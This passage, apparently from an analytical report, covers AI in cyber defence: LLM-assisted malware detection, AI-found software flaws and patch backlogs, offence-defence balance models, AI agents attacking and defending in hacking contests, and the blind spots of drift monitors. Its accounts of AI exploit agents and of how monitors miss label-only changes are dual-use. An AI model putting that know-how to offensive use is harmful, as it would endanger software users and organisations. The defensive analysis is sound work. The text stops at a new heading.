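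The finished system, Trident, judges each file by majority vote among these rules, a set of decision trees that examines the file without running it, and Gemini. It uses Gemini only when the rules and the trees disagree. The researchers built Trident using files from September 2019 and earlier in BODMAS, a public collection of dated Windows files. They tested it on files from the next twelve months without updating it.

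| Detector | New labels each month | Malware caught | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never retrained | none | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 1% of the previous month's files | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding uncertain cases | none | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trident | none | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The detectors aged differently, which these averages don't show. Over the year, the F1 of the trees that were never retrained fell from 0.975 to about 0.91, while Trident's ended where it started. In the first month, the trees missed less than 4% of the malware from families they had been trained on. In the final month, they missed 15%, while the rules missed 3%. The rules also did better than the trees on new families in eleven of the twelve months.

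Trident's lead over the retrained trees is small, and those trees had little new data. They were retrained on one percent of each month's files, about 66 on average, while Chen and colleagues used 200 apps a month for active learning on Android. But the labels were correct and available immediately, which no real company could count on. Trident's very low false positive rate is based on roughly ten wrongly flagged files.

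Gemini's training data may also have included information about this malware, since the files were years old by then. To check, the researchers collected nearly 5,000 malicious files first seen in 2026, after Gemini's training data ended. They had a newer version of the model write rules from most of these files and tested the rules on the other 589. The rules caught 93.9%, compared with 94.2% of the older malware, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their success. But all the new files were first seen in the same year, so this test didn't measure whether the rules become less effective over time.

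Trident can shorten a defender's lag when a new attack behaves like an old one, because it needs no fresh labels. A sandbox run can take five minutes or more, while antivirus verdicts can take weeks to settle. Most of the files its rules missed had nearly empty sandbox records. Some had crashed in the sandbox, and others had probably detected it and stayed inactive. Attackers who faced Trident would have a reason to hide from sandboxes more often, and a test on old files can't measure how quickly they would start.

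Examples from email and banking show less about speed. Google's figure for Gmail covers only volume, and the banking example is a single case. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an AI model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Catching fraud before the payment goes out avoids the wait for a label.

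### Finding flaws

The model at the bank was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in important software. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

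Results from the Firefox browser allow a comparison between two AI models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. While testing the later model, Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser.

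It is less clear how much of this increase comes from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

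Results from the code library curl support this view. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which reported five flaws. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so a new model had less to find there than it would in most software.

Epoch AI found a clearer improvement in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. This helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and leaves experts less to check during triage, the sorting of real and serious flaws from false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

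### The head start from restricted access

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes Glasswing as a "differential access program". Defenders get the model first, so they can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool for finding them.

Epoch AI's review allows a rough estimate of how long this advantage lasts. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would catch up around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and a competitor that kept that lead would catch up in about four months.

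In that time, defenders have to find a flaw, patch it and get their customers to install the patch. The head start on any one flaw can end sooner, because systems like exploit_agent can start from the published patch.

Access was also limited for defenders. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that Glasswing later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Everyone else depends on patches for the flaws that those organisations and Anthropic find.

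### From a report to a patch

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. For most serious findings, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then have to design the patch.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the company's public count as of 22 May. Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

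| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Reported flaws rose by more than six for every patch in those five months. The actual number of reports was higher still, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

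Many more findings had not reached a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real, so false alarms are not the main problem. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

Some of the backlog exists only because many of the reports were recent, and software companies and researchers usually allow 90 days for a repair before they publish a flaw. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, which makes the fixes harder to count. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

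In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably leaves out the other 455, in which case it will rise as the slower repairs are finished.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger about five months into the project, and found 421 patched flaws in one and 202 in the other. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its numbers while withholding the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because attackers could use them before users have installed the patches. Schneier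 also disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. When nearly every flaw is marked urgent, a maintainer with a hundred reports can't use Claude's ratings to decide where to start.

Writing a fix is probably not the main obstacle. Companies used Claude Security, a tool that scans their own software and proposes repairs, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code and had no volunteers to contact or disclosure to coordinate. The flaws may also have been easier to fix.

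OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced an effort to reduce volunteer maintainers' work. According to SecurityWeek, security researchers using OpenAI's models confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and develop a patch before contacting the maintainers, and more than 30 projects have joined. The maintainers still have to review the patch, since a mistake in it would reach everyone who uses the software.

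AI can slow triage for projects without such help, because anyone can now generate a plausible report of a flaw and somebody has to read it. CIS's *Security Stagflation* links the closure of some programmes for reporting flaws, including curl's, to more AI-generated reports than their reviewers could handle.

### From a patch to a protected computer

If AI speeds up the discovery and repair of flaws while customers install patches at the same pace, each customer will have more publicly known flaws unpatched at once.

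The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches that includes patching times. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the latest figures, which come from more than 13,000 organisations. The figures cover only flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been exploited, so organisations had good reason to patch them quickly.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
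|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws that the median organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |

The last two rows suggest that organisations patched about as many flaws as before but had more to patch, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to about four. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it is consistent with a fixed amount of staff time and a growing amount of work. The 43 days also probably understate the usual delay, since the median for all flaws could not be 43 days if only 26% were ever fully patched.

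Verizon (2026) notes that its data come from 2025, before the latest AI models, so Mythos Preview can't have caused the increase from 32 days to 43. The workload has probably grown since then. By May 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep getting larger.

Organisations are slow even in the first week, when speed matters most. Security Point Break (2026) reports from the same study that 60–70% of these flaws were still open seven days after detection, a share that has changed little over the years. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign reached its first victim four days after the public warning.

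In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, says it is easy to ask why people can't "just patch faster". Before a company installs a patch, it has to find every machine that runs the software and test whether the patch breaks anything that depends on it. Many patches require a restart, so a hospital or a bank may have to wait for a quiet night. The same few people often do this work for every product the company uses, so one urgent patch delays the others. AI may help with the inventory and the tests, but a hospital may still have to wait for a quiet night to restart its machines.

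Suppose a patch takes two weeks to write and a customer takes another 43 days to install it. If AI wrote the patch instantly, the total would fall from 57 days to 43, but attackers would still have 43 days to study the published patch and use it against the customer.

Defences that one company can apply for many customers avoid much of this wait. The two PHP flaws of October 2026 are an example. They were old, but researchers used AI to show that attackers could exploit them. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70% of all websites needed the patch. The internet company Cloudflare turned on firewall rules against the attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, the same day PHP's developers released the patch. Websites behind that firewall got some protection without their owners installing anything. But a firewall rule only blocks traffic that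 matches it, so the owners still needed the patch.

### When the fix causes the outage

Some website owners, including governments in Europe and the United States, took their sites offline while they updated PHP, according to AsiaOne's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (2026). *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developers had warned users the evening before to prepare for the patch. The owners accepted a few hours of downtime to avoid the risk of losing control of a server.

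Other outages come as a surprise. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline during what the agency said was routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a fuller explanation from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching in response to the PHP warning.

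That outage was one of several in the same week, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report an official link to AI-discovered flaws only for the one at the National Security Agency. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI had not caused it.

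Microsoft's case also shows that a slow rollout doesn't catch every mistake. The company began installing the faulty fix during the summer, and the outage came in November. Microsoft did not say whether the fix was related to security.

How long a company should test a patch depends on how soon it expects an attack. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, a week of testing cuts that chance to 0.2%, and a break-in would cost $5 million. If the chance of a break-in is 0.01% for each day without the patch, the expected cost is $10,000 for installing at once and $4,500 for testing first. If faster attackers raise the daily chance to 0.1%, the expected cost of testing first rises to $36,000, and installing at once becomes cheaper despite the higher risk of an outage.

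## The dispute over which side AI favours

AI has sped up some steps for attackers and others for defenders, and researchers disagree about which side gains more overall. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure a gain. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2025) asks what would happen if AI made all hacking and security work cheaper. Defenders might benefit more because they currently spend far more, or attackers might because they could afford more attacks.

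### A balance that changes with scale

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from military studies. If a country needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good, because invaders can go around it, but a wall twice as long may keep them out.

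They apply the same reasoning to the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker works hard enough to find *A* of them, and the defender works hard enough to find *D*. Each side finds a random selection, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

$$\min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

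| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help the attacker. Once each side finds more than half, further improvement helps the defender, and a defender who finds every flaw leaves the attacker none to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching could plausibly follow this pattern, favouring attackers at first and defenders in the long run.

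In the model, no new flaws appear, but real programs keep changing, and defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers add them. The two sides' discoveries are also unrelated in the model, but if both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. In the row where each side finds five flaws, a complete overlap would leave the attacker with none instead of 2.5.

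The least realistic assumption is that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, since patches take time to write and install. If a defender found all ten flaws but a customer had installed only six of the patches, attackers could still use the other four against that customer.

### Why attackers might gain more

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI would affect each.

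One argument that AI favours attackers is that they need only one success. If each attempt to break into a company has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. If AI agents make 1,000 attempts, success is almost certain, and the company would have to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1% to bring the attacker's overall chance back to 63%.

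Attackers can also tolerate failure better. The agents in the PaperCut campaign could retry failed targets, whereas one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. A hospital couldn't use an AI system that writes a faulty patch one time in ten, even though an attacker could use one whose exploits fail nine times in ten. Unreliable AI therefore tends to help attackers more than defenders, and Lohn recommends that developers prioritise reliability on routine tasks over novel abilities.

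Defenders often need approval before they act, which may include buying an AI tool, wiping an infected computer or changing the threshold of a spam filter. If approval takes a week, a model that does the technical work in a minute saves little time. Criminal groups are usually smaller and have fewer rules to follow.

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report, gives the rising cost of running the most capable models as another reason AI may favour attackers. Cost could matter a great deal for detectors, since an email provider that ran such a model on every message would pay to check billions of harmless ones. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current defensive tools find flaws but struggle to predict how attackers will exploit those flaws.

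The advantage of making many attempts has limits. Each failure can reveal the attacker's methods and servers. A company can also use several layers of defence, such as a firewall, antivirus software and network monitoring. If each of three layers independently stops 90% of attempts, only one in a thousand gets through. In May 2025, Lohn called layered defences promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn was warning that they could break down against attackers who adapt and work at scale. If an agent learns from each failure, the layers are less independent than the calculation assumes.

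### Why defenders might gain more

Software companies can search their own code for flaws before they release it. Customers don't have to install patches for the flaws a company fixes at that stage.

Defenders can also record nearly everything that happens on their networks. Most have too few staff to examine the records, but AI could do much of that work. Defenders can run large models on powerful servers, while an intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data out, and either may set off an alarm. Lohn notes that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder doing the same would risk detection.

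An article in Lawfare argues that AI will make the least difference when state-backed hackers attack large, wealthy organisations. These organisations have bigger networks, which produce more data, and defensive models tend to improve with more data.

Defenders can also slow an attack, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files. They can share what they learn, and one company can sometimes protect many others at once, as Cloudflare did with its firewall rules for PHP. Attackers who share a new technique risk alerting defenders who watch their forums.

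Early access to new models, as in Project Glasswing, also helps defenders, but only until attackers can run comparable open models on their own computers. Restricting access can shut out some defenders too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country may lose access to frontier models because of their price, a lack of infrastructure or another government's export rules, while its attackers still have them.

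### How Lohn divides the gains

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. Many of the changes AI brings can help both sides.

| Change | Gain for attackers | Gain for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Faster technical work | quicker exploits | quicker patches and tests |
| More agents | more attempts at once | more alerts investigated |
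| Cheaper expertise | less skilled people can attack | small organisations get expert help |
| More software written by AI | more code to attack | old, insecure code rewritten |
| AI built into products | new components to deceive | fewer human mistakes to exploit |

Lohn expects AI to help more with testing patches than with writing them, because installing patches has usually taken longer than developing them. Lohn also recommends funding live patching, which updates a system without restarting it. This would remove a delay that AI cannot shorten by writing code faster.

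The brief says that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does their routine work reliably and they keep up with new discoveries, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". It also predicts that attackers will benefit from preparing operations and replacing lost access faster. The longer study describes its judgements as preliminary. It lists nine arguments for each side but does not weigh them against each other, so the equal count is not evidence that the two sides are evenly matched.

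### Organisations that are slow to update

An average across all defenders could hide large differences between them. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most of the added risk will fall on "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

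They suggest that this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because there were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. Suppose an attack requires $5,000 of skilled work and has a 10% chance of earning $20,000. The expected income is $2,000, so the attacker doesn't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack earns an average profit of $1,500. Against a better-defended company, where the chance is 1%, it would still lose an average of $300.

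AI may also help attackers develop exploits sooner, so an organisation that matches today's best patching times could still be too slow. Murphy and Stone object that reasoning like Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumes defenders will respond by investing more. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender still finds only one flaw while the attacker's effort rises from one to ten, the number of usable flaws rises from 0.9 to 9.

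The survey shows that many companies are poorly protected, but it doesn't show that attackers now target them more often because of AI. The PaperCut attacks were the kind of broad campaign Murphy and Stone predicted, but one campaign can't establish a trend, and few of the victims lost control of their whole network. Some costs, such as that of laundering money, may also fall less than the cost of breaking in.

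Lohn describes a more hopeful possibility. If expert-level AI becomes widely available, small organisations might become harder to attack than large ones because they have fewer systems to protect. That depends on small organisations or their suppliers adopting the tools. Murphy and Stone accept that customers of companies like Google and Apple get some protection this way, but many organisations also run old or custom-made software that no large supplier looks after.

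### A contest between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested the question directly by having AI agents attack and defend at the same time in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to protect its own computer and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

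The two teams in each match give 46 results. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Fixed a flaw, kept services running and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better when they only had to fix a flaw. When they also had to keep services running, the difference between 11 and 13 could easily have been due to chance. More than half of the successful repairs came with some loss of service, though the repair did not always cause it.

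The researchers also found no significant difference on the strictest measure, but this doesn't show that the sides were equal. Attackers succeeded 13 times and defenders 7, and 46 results are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The results are also not fully independent, because both teams in a match had the same type of computer.

The choice of measure also makes the defenders look worse. If attackers broke into 13 computers, only seven of the other 33 count as complete defences, because the rest were not repaired or lost some service. Most owners would consider it a success if nobody broke into their computer, even if the defending agent had fixed nothing. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, and in the most common outcome neither team captured anything and both kept all their services running.

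Two of the paper's authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the contest, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. The researchers fixed their statistical plan before collecting the data, but they did not control for the difficulty of the computers or the order of the matches.

A live network differs from the contest in ways that could help either side. The defending agents had full control of their computers, knew that an attack was coming and needed nobody's approval to make changes. Real defenders rarely have all these advantages. The attacking agents, however, had only 15 minutes and could not choose an easier target or trick an employee. The matches were also too short to measure adaptation lag, since neither side had to recover from a block and return days later with a new approach. Newer models are much better at developing exploits, so the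 percentages may already be out of date.

### Assessments from 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February and guided by more than 100 experts, concluded that it was uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. It says the balance will depend partly on who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards developers follow. Defenders lack standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt where failures are dangerous, whereas attackers don't have to wait for such checks.

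The report also said that nobody had reported AI carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack without human help. That changed in November, when Google's analysts reported that criminals were using a fully autonomous attack system.

A later study is somewhat encouraging for defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American companies in Project Glasswing with technology firms, mainly Chinese, that could not get access to the project's AI model. Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the others. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure.

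Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict this fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit if defenders were finding flaws first. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall may come from the increase in disclosures. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws and then 14 of 2,000, the share halves even though the number exploited is the same. The extra disclosures did not seem to help attackers, although it was reasonable to worry that they would, but there is no clear sign that attacks became rarer.

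Mosk notes that Anthropic chose the companies, that Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules and that the data do not show when users installed the patches. The study therefore cannot resolve Murphy and Stone's concern about slow organisations. It did find that outside researchers, who are paid for reporting flaws, switched to other companies' software when the Glasswing companies began finding more flaws themselves. If attackers did the same, companies without access could face more attacks.

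### When there is nothing to patch

Most of this debate is about software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for future work, and Bengio and colleagues excluded it from their section on cyberattacks. Bengio's group judged that AI had very likely contributed to the recent increase in phishing and deepfakes, but that is little evidence of how much defenders had gained from AI.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run advantage for defenders depends on saturation, when the defender has covered every route an attacker could take. A program has a limited number of flaws, but a scam can be written in practically unlimited ways. Their analysis of missile defence may be a closer comparison for scams. Each interceptor can miss, and defenders may never be able to cover every path, so hits can increase even when missiles and interceptors both increase. If a filter stops 99% of a million phishing messages,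 10,000 get through. If AI lets the senders produce ten million, 100,000 get through unless the filter improves.

The comparison isn't exact, because an interceptor works only once, while a filter can check any number of messages. One good rule can also block millions of variations. Scammers still need accounts and phone numbers, which are harder to multiply than text.

Hoffman (2021) explains in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* that developers cannot simply patch a machine-learning detector as they would an ordinary program, because its weaknesses come from how it draws conclusions from data. Training a detector to resist one kind of deception can leave it open to another. Hoffman was exploring a worst case and relied largely on laboratory research, but ordinary filters have a similar problem, since making one stricter usually blocks more legitimate messages.

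Several of the arguments about software therefore need changing before they apply to fraud, spam and bots.

| Argument | Software flaws | Fraud, spam and bots |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need one success | often true | true for one large transfer, but a spammer needs many deliveries |
| Defenders can search first | they can test code before release | they can't list every future scam |
| Updates are slow | customers take weeks to install patches | a provider can update one central filter, but labels may take weeks |
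| Defenders see more data | mostly on their own networks | a large platform sees activity across all its users |
| Restricting new models helps | it may delay new exploits | it helps less, because older models can already write scams |

Central filters also change Murphy and Stone's argument about slow organisations. A small company that uses Gmail gets a new spam filter as soon as Google turns it on, without its own staff doing anything. The company is still exposed if a scammer phones an employee, or if it has no rule for checking a supplier's new bank details.

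Such a rule is probably the closest thing to a patch for fraud, because it can stop a whole type of scam however well AI writes the message. But most of the people it inconveniences are honest. Suppose a bank handles a million payments to new recipients, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and holding each payment for a day would stop 900 of the frauds. The hold would also delay 999,000 genuine payments.

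## What continually learning monitors would need to deliver

A continually learning monitor is a detector that keeps updating on new data while in use, ideally with some check on whether it still works. It is meant to be more selective than a rule that holds every payment to a new recipient.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) calls for systems that can learn continuously while attackers try to defeat them, and for limits on the damage when a system fails. Chen and colleagues add that a monitor should work with limited expert labour and stay good at detecting old attacks. Stein and colleagues at Facebook wanted a system that could respond to a campaign before it spread.

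| Requirement | Closest result so far | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Respond while the attack still works | an Android detector recovered from a new ransomware family in about a month | most victims of a typical phishing page arrive within hours |
| Warn before labels arrive | the best label-free signal for Windows malware families had a correlation of 0.42 with changes in accuracy | signals were weaker for telling malware from harmless files |
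| Raise few false alarms | 0.48% of harmless Android apps flagged | too many for a large service |
| Need little expert labour | 200 labels a month kept missed malware to 9% | 28% missed on newer apps |
| Keep recognising old attacks | retraining on all past years gave an F1 of 0.89, against 0.73 for new data alone | a small store of old examples reached only 0.81 |
| Resist corrupted data | a revised detector reportedly stopped poisoning itself | deliberate poisoning remains an open problem |
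| Reverse a bad update safely | Meta's response system dropped a faulty challenge within two days | the fault was in a response, not in a detector |

These results come from different systems, and a working monitor would have to meet all seven requirements at once.

### False alarms at a million items a day

The false positive rate of 0.48% comes from Chen and colleagues. If a service handled a million harmless items a day, the same rate would produce

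$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0048 = 4{,}800$$

false alarms a day, or 144,000 in a 30-day month. The study assumed that experts could label 200 apps a month, so one day's false alarms would use up two years of their work. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the service would need 50 people working eight-hour days just to clear the false ones.

The study had only about 3,600 harmless apps a month, so the same rate meant about 17 false alarms a month. A service that handles a million harmless items a day could stay within 200 false alarms a month only if its detector wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless item in 150,000. Even Trident's rate of 0.03% would produce 300 false alarms a day.

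A service can handle some alarms without an expert by blocking items automatically or asking users to pass a challenge. But false alarms then burden honest users, and the service may never learn which alarms were false.

Tests for drift in a monitor can also raise false alarms. If a company runs one test a day, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025) address this problem with statistical process control, a set of methods for detecting when a process has moved outside its normal range. They tested their method in simulations.

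Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured how often repeated checks lead to false alarms. They used a threshold that chance alone should cross in only about 0.3% of checks. In simulations where nothing changed, between 8% and 68% of runs still had at least one false alarm, depending on how quickly the monitor discounted old data.

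The researchers then raised the threshold until only 5% of unchanged runs had a false alarm. This worked on shuffled data, but on electricity-market and airline records in their original order, the new threshold gave false alarms in 68–99% of runs because the data were always changing a little. Thresholds high enough to prevent those alarms left almost no ability to detect the damage the researchers had added. Neither dataset involves attackers, but fraud and malware data also change for ordinary reasons.

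A rise in missed attacks is especially hard to confirm because attacks are rare. In simulations with every label available, the share of attacks caught suddenly fell by 20 percentage points. The monitor detected this fall in only 19% of runs when about 25 attacks followed it, and in 85% of runs when about 250 did.

### Estimating accuracy before labels arrive

A company with no recent labels can try to estimate its detector's current accuracy from old ones using importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble today's data. Suppose a fraud detector was right on 90% of online payments and 98% of shop payments when each type made up half the total, for an overall accuracy of 94%. If online payments now make up 80% of the total, the estimate falls to 91.6%.

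This assumes that the detector is still right on 90% of online payments. If a new type of fraud has cut that figure to 80%, the detector's real overall accuracy is 83.6%, and reweighting the old labels cannot reveal the drop. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed.

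Other methods estimate accuracy from the detector's confidence in its verdicts. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes several. Average Confidence uses the mean confidence as the estimate. Average Threshold Confidence uses labelled data to choose a cutoff. If the detector was right on 95% of those examples, the cutoff is the confidence level that 95% of them exceeded. If only 90% of new items exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 90%.

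Both methods can fail when attackers make ordinary-looking inputs more likely to be malicious. Suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 payments a 1% chance of being fraudulent and approves them all. These scores imply 100 frauds, so the detector's estimated accuracy is 99%. A gang then begins a fraud that resembles honest shopping, and 400 of the next 10,000 payments are fraudulent. If the detector still scores each payment at 1%, its estimated accuracy stays at 99% while its real accuracy falls to 96%. New labels would let the company correct the scores, but the estimate was meant to avoid the wait for those labels.

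A detector's confidence scores can mislead even without drift. Prati and de Faria tested a card-fraud detector trained on artificially balanced data, which made its scores far too high. Most of the missing labels belonged to payments it had flagged. When the researchers used its raw scores in place of those labels, they estimated an F1 of 0.947, but the real F1 was 0.012. Adjusting the scores to match labels that had already arrived brought the estimate down to 0.011.

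### Indirect warning signs

Proxy monitoring looks for indirect signs that a detector has got worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds and the weaknesses of each.

| Warning sign | Typical wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's scores shift | minutes to hours | new fraud may get ordinary scores |
| The inputs shift | minutes to hours | many shifts are harmless |
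| The detector becomes less certain | minutes to hours | it can be confidently wrong |
| Two models disagree more often | minutes to hours | both can make the same mistake |
| Complaints or manual reviews increase | days to weeks | staffing and policy changes have similar effects |
| The first labels to arrive look worse | days to weeks | early labels may be unrepresentative |
| Rules or outside alerts supply rough labels | minutes to hours | attackers may avoid those rules too |

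Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online payments made over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. After training a simple fraud detector on the first 30 days, Solozobov ran the monitors on five further 30-day periods with three kinds of artificial change added. The first put random noise into three of the inputs, the second combined noise with changed labels, and the third relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate without changing the inputs.

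The monitors gave a warning in all five periods when the inputs changed, whether or not the labels also changed. They gave none when only the labels changed, even though the detector's F1 fell to 0.008 by the end. The lack of warnings was certain in advance because nothing the monitors received had changed. It doesn't show how often real attackers change their methods without changing the inputs.

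The perfect result on changed inputs also relied on a comparison with an unaltered copy of the same data, which a real company would not have. Solozobov counted a warning when a combined score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the artificial change. The combined score also fell from 0.75 to 0.29 when Solozobov added no change, mainly because the available labels became older and less complete. This is deliberate, because the score measures whether a company has enough evidence to rely on its detector, and old evidence is a reason for doubt. But it means the test gives no ordinary false-alarm rate for drift.

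Solozobov concludes that companies still need to check real labels regularly. The test's 30-day periods are far too long for a phishing page that lasts a day, though a company could run the same checks every hour.

### Random audits

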